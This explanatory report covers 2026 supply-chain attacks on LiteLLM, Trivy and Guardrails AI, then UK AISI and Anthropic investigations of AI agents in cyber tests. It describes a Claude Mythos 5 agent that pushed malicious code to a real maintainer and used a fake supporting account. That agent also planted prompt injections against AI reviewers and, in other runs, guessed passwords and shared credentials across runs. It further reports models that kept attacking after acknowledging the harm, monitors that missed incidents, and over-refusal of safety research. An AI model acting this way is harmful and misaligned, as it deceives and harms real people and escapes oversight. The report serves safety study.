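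The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both versions stole passwords, keys and other credentials. The company found no malicious code in the main branch of its repository.

Version 1.82.8 also had a bug that could crash the computer it ran on. An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its product, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to investigate why a laptop had frozen, and reported the package to PyPI. A code editor plugin had installed the new version as a dependency, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). As with the xz backdoor, people found the attack quickly because the attackers had been careless. FutureSearch adds that AI tools now let developers with no security training report attacks much faster.

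Published figures for the exposure differ a lot:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch, as reported by Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

The longest reported time is the most believable. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so it could hardly have acted within 46 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* also puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, more than an hour after the first malicious upload. The two download counts work out to roughly 1,000 and 800 a minute, so they probably differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time.

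The number of victims is unknown because automated systems may download the same package many times a day. PyPI compared the downloads with LiteLLM's normal traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

### The AI bot and the false accounts

The claim that an autonomous AI agent broke into Trivy comes largely from *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), published by a company that sells protection for build pipelines. In late February, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw sent pull requests to at least seven projects. The projects' automatic checks ran strangers' code before anyone had reviewed it and gave that code access to the projects' credentials. The account called itself an "autonomous security research agent" and named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as its model.

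The account certainly took part in the February break-in. On February 28 its code ran in Trivy's pipeline, and 19 minutes later a commit under the account's name was pushed directly to the repository. Whoever held the stolen token also made the repository private and deleted years of releases.

But another account probably took the token before the bot account did. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes a pull request from that account about five hours before the main campaign began, which probably gave it the token within ten minutes. The account had existed since mid-January and had already tried the same method on another company's test repository. After studying the audit logs, a Trivy maintainer concluded that the two accounts were "likely the same attacker".

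An AI agent may well have done much of the work, since the account attacked several projects in different ways in quick succession. The evidence that it acted without a person is much weaker, because anyone can write "autonomous" in a profile. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) more cautiously calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

It is also uncertain whether the same people carried out the March attack. The March malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security thinks the name could have been planted to mislead investigators, but finds it plausible that TeamPCP was responsible because the tools resemble the group's earlier ones.

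Trivy's mistake would have been just as dangerous if a person had exploited it by hand. BoostSecurity's scanner flagged it on November 29, 2025, three months before the theft. An agent mainly lets an attacker search more projects for such mistakes in a week.

In one of the other projects, the account also tried to manipulate an AI reviewer, Claude Code, by replacing the project instructions file it reads. The new file told Claude Code to make an unauthorized change and post a false approval. Claude Code refused both attempts and warned the maintainers. The project had also denied it permission to change files, which would have limited the damage if the trick had worked.

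The reports of false accounts are better supported. Just after midnight UTC on March 20, many accounts filled the Trivy warning thread with empty praise. BoostSecurity counted 47 accounts in 12 seconds, and ramimac (2026) counted 96 in about half a minute. Both counts could be right, since they cover different lengths of time. The attackers had already deleted the thread about the February break-in, which made it harder to connect the two attacks.

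The same thing happened to LiteLLM. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI package* reports more than 50 accounts in the warning threads, while FutureSearch puts the number in the hundreds. Somebody also used the project owner's account to close the warning as "not planned".

The fake accounts only had to hide a warning for an hour or two while people kept installing the package. BoostSecurity counted 47 of these accounts. Two-thirds were over two years old and had realistic histories, so their age would not have revealed they were fake.

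### Guardrails AI

The attack on Guardrails AI was simpler. According to the maintainers' advisory, as summarized by the security company Gurucul, an attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories. This exposed the publishing secrets, which the attacker used to upload version 0.10.1 to PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on May 11, the time given in *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

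Security researchers identified the package within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. Debian's *CVE-2026-45758* includes the maintainers' later findings that the malicious version had sent no requests to their infrastructure, and that they found no evidence in their logs that anyone had taken user data through their systems. This is reassuring about the company's servers, but users were still at risk because the malware stole credentials from the computers that installed it and did not need to send them to Guardrails AI.

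OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP and links it to a worm called "Mini Shai-Hulud". The worm steals credentials and infects every package those credentials give access to. According to LiteLLM (2026), on May 11 the same campaign produced malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the official library of the AI company Mistral. The attackers might have obtained the employee's token through an earlier infection or through ordinary phishing.

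GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* (2026) contains conflicting entries. One gives the May 11 date, while another dates the attack to May 19 and attributes it to the takeover of a PyPI account. The later date must be wrong for this release, because OSV had published its warning by May 12. "Account takeover" may just be a loose description of stolen publishing secrets.

The official description also warns anyone who installed the package "on May 11", which is misleading outside the Americas. At 6 p.m. Pacific time on May 11, it was already 9 a.m. on May 12 in Singapore, so a researcher who installed the package there that morning could wrongly conclude from the warning that they were safe. A separate advisory in the Python community's database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), did not appear until June 5, more than three weeks after the attack.

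### How safety tools were exposed

In the Guardrails AI case, the safety tool itself contained the malware. A team that installed the new version to filter its model's output could have had the keys to that model stolen, along with many other credentials on the machine.

LiteLLM could reach safety tools as a dependency. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* found 2,337 packages that depended on it directly. Of these, 1,671 set no limit on the version, and 383 set limits that still allowed a malicious one. The remaining 283 were protected. The count excludes packages that depended on LiteLLM indirectly, so the true exposure was larger.

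These totals don't separate evaluation harnesses and guardrail libraries from other software, and neither PyPI's report nor LiteLLM's statements describe harm to any particular harness or library. The lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety, because a stolen key wouldn't change an evaluation's scores. To check whether a harness was exposed, its maintainers would need its dependency list as of March 24. If LiteLLM was an optional extra, only users who had chosen to install it were exposed. A harness that didn't list LiteLLM could still have received it through an agent framework, much as FutureSearch's engineer received it through a plugin.

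Trend Micro, another security company, concluded that the March campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. The attackers wanted credentials, and LiteLLM was useful to them because it handles so many. Such attackers could therefore steal an evaluator's key to an unreleased model without knowing that the evaluator existed.

### Why vetting people would not have helped

These attackers, like the one at Codecov, used honest people's credentials, whereas Jia Tan worked for more than two years to earn the right to publish. Debian's identity check, gVisor's requirement of six months of work and a list of vouched contributors would all have approved the real maintainers.

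The first step at Trivy is a partial exception, because a stranger opened a pull request. The pipeline ran the code automatically, so no maintainer had to trust that person or accept the change. GitHub lets projects accept pull requests only from collaborators, which would have blocked this route but also shut out every honest newcomer. A project can get the same protection by never running unreviewed code with access to its secrets. PyPI recommends avoiding the kind of workflow that made the first step at Trivy possible.

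Maintainers therefore need to know which programs, as well as which people, can publish a release. Nobody at LiteLLM had decided to give a vulnerability scanner that right, which is the most dangerous one a maintainer has. But the scanner could read the publishing token, so anyone who controlled the scanner could publish a release.

### What trusted publishing and attestations would have shown

With trusted publishing, LiteLLM's pipeline would have had no long-lived PyPI token for Trivy to steal. The shared environment would still have been a weakness, because malicious code inside the publishing step could have requested a short-lived token from PyPI.

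A missing attestation could have exposed the March releases, since the attackers uploaded them from outside LiteLLM's own workflow and could not have signed as that workflow. But users notice a missing attestation only if earlier releases had one, and LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the attack. FutureSearch found a simpler clue on GitHub, where version 1.82.8 had no matching tag or release.

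It is harder to judge whether trusted publishing would have prevented the Guardrails AI attack. It would have removed the stored publishing secrets that the attacker used. But an attacker who could start the company's workflows might also have been able to start the publishing workflow, and the malicious package would then have carried a valid attestation. PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release before the pipeline publishes it. That would probably have helped, unless the attacker could also have used the stolen token to approve the release.

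In Trivy's case, an attestation would have looked nearly normal. The attackers ran the project's real release workflow on a malicious commit that belonged to no branch and carried a real maintainer's name. A user who checked only the repository and the workflow would have seen nothing unusual, though looking up the commit might have revealed that it was unsigned.

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its pipeline, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its container images. These measures did not prevent a malicious release later that year. On October 21, by the company's own account, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0, which stole credentials. LiteLLM first said that the attacker had got past several independent controls, but later warned that some of its early conclusions were wrong.

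In March, a user could have found the mismatch between PyPI and GitHub. In October, the signature correctly identified LiteLLM's pipeline, but the attacker had compromised that pipeline. According to LiteLLM's incident page, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key in November, which leaves one less key to steal.

### Defenses for dependencies and their costs

A lock file should record each package's version and hash, so that the installer can refuse any file that doesn't match. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image, which pinned its dependencies, or anyone using a lock file made before the attack. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without hashes isn't a proper lock file.

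FutureSearch points out that a project's lock file protects the project's own installations but not the people who install it as a library. Libraries usually accept a range of dependency versions so that they can work alongside other packages. A research team that runs a harness therefore needs its own lock file, even if the harness's developers have one, and someone has to keep it up to date.

Components of the build pipeline also need to be pinned to a commit, but pinning doesn't help if the commit itself is malicious. The attackers who compromised Trivy changed its release workflow to pin one component to their own commit, which looked like good security practice.

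**Short-lived credentials** make theft less useful because the thief has to act before they expire. According to BoostSecurity, Trivy's attackers could use their token 20 days after stealing it because the team had apparently never replaced it. Short-lived credentials take some work to set up and make the project more dependent on GitHub or a similar service. They protect best when the publishing step is isolated from tests and scans, as in the pipeline LiteLLM redesigned after March.

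Installers such as pip and uv can ignore any release less than, say, three days old, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. A cooldown would have been very effective here, since PyPI quarantined LiteLLM's malicious versions in two and a half hours. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine the malicious versions of telnyx, a telephone-services package that the same attackers compromised on March 27, according to Datadog.

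A cooldown would not have helped with the xz backdoor, which went undetected for about five weeks. It also may not protect a pipeline that uses an old tag, because attackers can move the tag without publishing a new version.

Waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. LiteLLM announced in the fall of 2026 that it would privately give organizations fixes for its most severe flaws before publishing them, because AI agents can help attackers exploit a flaw before users upgrade. PyPI advises combining a cooldown with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities, so that urgent fixes can skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, do this by default.

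If everyone waited three days to install new releases, fewer people would discover a bad one early enough to warn the rest. FutureSearch's engineer found the LiteLLM malware because the plugin had installed it six minutes after its release. People who wait are partly relying on others who don't, though researchers who scan new packages would still catch some attacks if everyone waited.

LiteLLM avoided the malicious Mistral package in May because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the company's library. An evaluation harness could likewise replace LiteLLM with its own connection to each AI company. The harness's maintainers would then have to repair those connections whenever a company changed its service, and their mistakes could corrupt results. This makes sense for a harness that tests models from two or three companies. For one that supports dozens, it is probably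 better to keep LiteLLM as an optional dependency pinned to a specific version, ideally on a machine that holds only the keys for the current test.

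## An AI agent tries to get malicious code merged, July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade the maintainer of a small open-source project to merge malicious code, an older method that the attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM and Guardrails AI had not needed. The agent sent a pull request and argued for it under invented names, but a stranger read the code and warned the maintainer. The agent was running Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in a test by UK AISI, the institute that developed Inspect. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Unlike the people who investigated hackerbot-claw, the institute had run the agent itself and could read its records afterwards.

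### The test and its conditions

UK AISI was measuring how well models can break into computer systems. In each run an agent tried to solve a capture-the-flag challenge, which means finding a protected piece of data (the "flag") in a simulated network. The institute ran seven models on two such networks. Some of the agents took what it calls unsanctioned actions, which went beyond the test and onto the live internet. The totals come from UK AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026), and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine runs for Mythos 5:

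| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. Five of the seven models took no such actions, which matters as much as what Mythos 5 did. But 44 runs is a small sample. Even if those five models misbehaved in 7% of runs, there would be about a 1 in 25 chance of seeing no cases.

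The institute had deliberately made the conditions permissive to find out the most the models could do. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that was isolated except for its internet access, and none broke out or attacked the institute's other systems.

Some of the instructions were also wrong. Agents on the harder network received the prompt for the easier one, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that this put the intended route to the flag off limits, making the challenge very difficult and perhaps impossible to solve within the rules. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs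 with faulty instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The error can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because UK AISI saw similar behavior in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute had also never told the agents to leave real people alone, and it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well would need that instruction.

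### The pull request and its false supporter

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted approaches, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and searched there for software the machine might download. It chose a project called myNetwork, whose developer had nothing to do with the test. One of its clues was that the developer's email domain also appeared in the test network's records, but this was weak evidence because the domain belonged to a mail provider.

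The agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks, created an account and submitted a pull request containing a dropper, a program that installs other malware. It also emailed the developer to urge approval. In another of the developer's projects, it posted an issue containing a prompt injection, a hidden instruction to an AI system, aimed at the developer's coding assistant. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports five file transfers from invented senders. Two contained malicious files, and the other three were used to urge approval of the pull request.

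An outsider, Sinan Can Demir, then publicly warned that the code was malicious. The agent edited the pull request to look harmless and claimed that the bad code was left over from private testing. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent tried to add the malicious code again while appearing to correct this "honest mistake". The agent also used a second account to join the discussion, posing as a myNetwork user who had independently reviewed the change and found it safe. It timed the comments from the two accounts so that they would seem unrelated.

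The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. Mythos 5 kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process in one run.

UK AISI discovered the activity on the morning of July 28, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. UK AISI had not been monitoring the agents as they worked. GitHub later suspended the fake accounts, according to Reuters (2026). Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had gone from autonomous hacking to "interactive deception".

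### The student who read the code

Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the malware because of a job hunt, according to Reuters. He read the pull request, recognized the dropper and warned the maintainer. Then two accounts replied that he was wrong. Demir didn't know that an AI agent was writing for both accounts, and he began to doubt his conclusion.

Demir settled the question by testing the code rather than judging who sounded more convincing. He ran it in an isolated container, used Claude to help analyze it, and confirmed that it was malicious. According to Socket, the test briefly let the agent run commands inside the container, but the agent couldn't get out or retrieve any credentials. If Demir had run the code directly on his laptop, the agent could probably have reached anything on it.

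In its summary, UK AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code, though it also mentions a member of the public who tested the code. In SC Media's fuller account, Demir found the problem and the maintainer acted on his warning. The maintainer might have spotted it anyway. The institute concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

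The usual signs that a contributor can be trusted would not have helped Demir much. The pull request's author was polite, answered criticism and corrected mistakes, and a second user supported the request, but an agent can produce all of these signs in minutes. Reading the code and running it in isolation took more effort, but the agent couldn't change the result by arguing.

### The other runs

Anthropic also examined eight other Mythos 5 runs, which XenoSpectrum summarizes. In six, the model repeatedly guessed passwords for the computer it was running on. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer. Claude was useful to Demir as an assistant, but a project that relied on an AI reviewer alone would have had no other check if those instructions had worked.

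One Mythos 5 agent published its own GitHub credentials so that other agents on the same challenge could use them, and later left written instructions for working together, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI confirms that later agents found and used what earlier ones had left. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions instead involved making its attack tools reachable from the public internet.

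The institute found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm. UK AISI's technical report also describes Mythos 5 pulling back at times from more extensive hacking, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*.

### A malicious package that needed no reviewer

Mythos 5 had more success in one of Anthropic's own tests, another capture-the-flag challenge, because it chose a route that didn't go through a maintainer. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

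This incident is the worst of four in Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026). Anyone can publish a new package on PyPI without a second person's approval, whereas at myNetwork the model had to get past a maintainer. This difference is a good argument for review, even by one part-time volunteer. It also shows why developers of evaluation harnesses should be careful about new dependencies, since a package can be on PyPI without anyone having reviewed it.

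In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept stating that it was in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. The model had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real and had explained it away. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said.

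Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents, so the company widened its search for further cases to roughly 481 million. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. This result deserves some weight because the search was so large, but it depends on an AI model recognizing misconduct by other versions of itself.

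Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the PyPI case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior. A project that uses an AI reviewer might therefore have it judge a change before it reads the author's explanation.

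### Replaying the attack on myNetwork

On October 23, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the myNetwork attack. Both concern alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. The incident had left unclear whether Mythos 5 believed the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It had called them "personas", but its recorded reasoning also included the thought that GitHub was "genuinely real".

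Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for UK AISI by replaying the run with changes. A long task produces more text than a model can keep in view, so the software around the model periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and did the following:

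1. They replaced words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people and systems as simulated, with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications. Each suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system invented the responses from GitHub and other services, so nothing reached the internet.
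4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But its behavior when it resumed the task didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every trial. When they then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 trials. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one.

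Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacking while stating, when asked, that this would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what models said and what they did was clear in just three, all from Anthropic. Models that stopped typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer, so an agent that gives up may still leave something harmful behind.

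Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the whole project was staged. These are some of the signs it cited:

| Sign that Mythos 5 took as evidence of staging | Share of its answers | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The repository has an instructions file for Claude | 90% | The maintainer uses Claude to write code |
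| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many developers mention them |
| The profile or project page invites contributions | 49% | Open-source projects often do |
| The maintainer merges their own changes very quickly | 45% | The maintainer works with AI agents |
| Releases have only a few downloads | 43% | The project is small |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Most of this would be true of thousands of real projects, which is uncomfortable for anyone who maintains a small one with AI help. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but their evidence is only indirect.

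The researchers knew the maintainer was real when they compiled the list of bad arguments, and people spot bad arguments more easily when they know the conclusion is false. An AI model, Opus 5, also did the classifying. The trials with 16 clarifications are stronger evidence because they measure what the model did and don't depend on anyone's view of its arguments.

### One hundred simulated scenarios

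UK AISI also tested whether the incident was a fluke. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 invented scenarios, with two to five runs of each. In every scenario, the model had a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge, such as an open-source maintainer, and what reasons it gave when it didn't.

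| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
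| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Four of the eight models tried it in 1% of runs or fewer, even though the scenarios were built to elicit it. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% is a single run out of 300. So not every capable model does this as soon as it gets stuck.

The two zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks, and mostly gave up on delivering them because of obstacles. A more capable model could overcome the same obstacles, and OpenAI's two later models did attack more often. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low. It ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, and it had created a fake identity in 27% of them.

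GPT-6 Astra's 32% is the hardest figure to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It might have behaved differently on the real internet, but its attacks still broke the rules of the challenge. The other models' results are more informative because those models stated more often that the outside services were real than that they were simulated.

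### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic's later models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5. UK AISI and Anthropic agree on this but explain it differently. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

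Anthropic has some evidence for its explanation. Its September assessment reported that biased reasoning had generally declined from one production model to the next, and that more alignment training reduced it on a test kept out of training. The second finding is useful because Anthropic changed the training and measured the effect. But the test measures biased reasoning, which is only one part of an attack, and a model might recognize that test too.

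*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimates of how often its models treat an audit as a test and let this affect a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. These estimates come from general audits, not hacking challenges, and they don't include Mythos 5. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. Settling the dispute would require comparing the same model's behavior with and without the suspicion that it is being tested.

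Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident in a challenge whose only solution was outside the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But in UK AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two tests count different actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model's rate of harmful actions depends heavily on the situation. Maintainers therefore shouldn't treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

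The newer models acted harmfully in Anthropic's replay only after stating that their environment was simulated, and again they were right. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behavior anyway, because models have made the same statement on the real internet and acted on it. That seems the safer policy, since a malicious pull request is just as harmful to a maintainer when its author believed the maintainer wasn't real.

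### Coding assistants and safety research

Unlike in this incident, an ordinary AI-authored contribution starts when someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug or add a feature, with the usual filters on and no instruction to break into anything. For a project such as Inspect, the closest published evidence comes from tests of whether coding assistants sabotage safety research when they get the chance.

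Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four leading models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with safety research. Such refusals are a nuisance for a project that depends on AI assistance, but they are much less dangerous than a faulty scorer that nobody notices, because they are open. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes a later test of four newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5. None of them started to sabotage the work unprompted.

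These null results are at least as relevant to ordinary contributions as the July incident, and probably more so, because the task is closer to what contributors ask their agents to do. But a model might hide sabotage too well for anyone to confirm it, or behave well only because it suspects a test. Anthropic's checks before release also did not reveal that Mythos 5 had problems this severe, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that looked real in some ways and artificial in others and had no permitted solution.

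The two sets of findings are consistent. The sabotage tests examined whether a model would turn against the work it was doing, whereas in the July incident Mythos 5 attacked an outsider to finish its work. Anthropic also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its own four incidents. So the published evidence gives little reason to expect a coding agent to plant a backdoor in an evaluation harness out of hostility to safety research, and an agent that can't finish its task is a more realistic worry.

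The incident can't show how often that happens in ordinary use. In August, UK AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But an ordinary agent can get stuck in a mild version of Mythos 5's position if someone tells it to get a change merged and the maintainer refuses. The agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer did so just after its change was closed.

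The incident shows that a model can choose a target, write a malicious change, invent a supporter and answer objections without human direction, as Mythos 5 did. Someone who wanted an agent to do this could presumably arrange it if they had a capable enough model without filters. This may matter more to maintainers than what Mythos 5 believed.

### Compared with xz-utils

Mythos 5's methods resembled those of the xz-utils attack, but the two attempts differed in speed and in where they failed. The 34-hour figure in the table is from The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

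| | xz-utils | myNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About two years and four months from the first patch to the first backdoored release | 34 hours |
| False identities | Jia Tan and at least two apparent sock puppets, probably three, plus some accounts that backed the last update | Two GitHub accounts, plus the invented senders of five file transfers |
| Rights gained | Co-maintainer, with control of releases | None |
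| Where the malicious code was | Split between the repository and the release archive | In the pull request |
| Who noticed | An engineer investigating slow logins, about five weeks after release | A student reading the change, before anyone merged it |

Jia Tan's campaign took about 600 times as long as Mythos 5's, most of it spent earning the right to publish. Mythos 5 skipped this stage, and its haste made it much easier to catch. It had to show its code publicly from an account with no history, and it needed a second invented person to make up for that missing history.

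The false supporters may also have mattered less than they seem to. Lasse Collin might have promoted Tan without them. At myNetwork, the second account made Demir doubt himself, but it didn't change what the code did when he ran it. Pressure seems to work best on decisions about people, such as whom to promote, because these can't be tested the way code can be by running it in a container.

Mythos 5 could not have spent two years on its attempt, because each run ended when it reached its limit. But the agents in UK AISI's test had already begun to leave accounts and instructions for later agents to find, and a person running such agents could easily pass on an account's history from one run to the next. If an agent built up a good record that way before misusing it, a careful reader like Demir would have nothing suspicious to find until the misuse began.

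## Inspect Evals, from open submissions to pre-approved contributors

The myNetwork maintainer was lucky that a stranger read the malicious pull request, and an open project can't count on that. Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, invited changes from anyone for about two years. Its users include UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organization RAND, according to Manifund. In May 2026 the maintainers stopped taking new evaluations into their own repository. By late September they accepted pull requests only from people they had approved in advance.

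Inspect and Inspect Evals have different maintainers, which even insiders find confusing. Jay, head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, explained in a forum comment that Arcadia Impact ran the collection under contract to UK AISI, with remote contractors as developers. By September 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, but the page for that month's release, UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), still named the institute as the package's author. Someone who trusts the package because of the institute's name is therefore relying mostly on people who work elsewhere.

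### Volunteer cohorts and staged review

The collection began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect. When Allaire announced it later that year, its maintainers had already merged evaluations from more than a dozen users and were asking for more. Contributors typically took a published benchmark and rewrote it to run in Inspect, so that other researchers wouldn't have to struggle with the original code.

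Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how the maintainers organized this work as the collection grew past 70 evaluations. They ran five-week cohorts of volunteers, with one technical project manager overseeing five to ten engineers. Each cohort went through four stages:

1. Volunteers spent a week learning how the project worked.
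2. Each volunteer wrote a plan covering what the evaluation would measure, how it would score answers and how to verify it. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan.
3. Volunteers wrote the code and opened draft pull requests, which the project manager and a fellow volunteer also reviewed.
4. They submitted the final pull request with a report of the results.

People outside the cohorts could pick a benchmark from a public list of requests and follow a written guide. The maintainers answered their questions and reviewed their code.

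A project manager who has worked with someone for five weeks knows more about them than they could learn from a pull request. Some volunteers became much more involved. According to Manifund, one who joined in July 2024 was working under contract as the project's main senior engineer by January 2025. That is about the six months that Debian and gVisor ask for, and here too the maintainers had a record of work to judge.

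Every contribution, from inside or outside the cohorts, had to pass automated tests. Reviewers read logs to check that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, and to look for models that earned points by cheating. A leading model's score also had to come within 5% of the published result. Someone had to investigate larger differences, which were fairly common because the original researchers often hadn't published their exact settings. To save money, contributors often ran only 10% to 20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would buy.

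These checks are better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate changes. Suppose someone contributes a test of 1,000 questions and alters 20 entries in the answer key. On the full test, a model that should score 60% would gain or lose at most two points, which is within the tolerance. If the contributor runs only 100 random questions, there is about a 12% chance that the sample will include none of the altered ones. With a sample that small, even a perfect copy of the benchmark would miss the published score by more than five points about a quarter of the time, so reviewers would soon get used to differences with innocent explanations.

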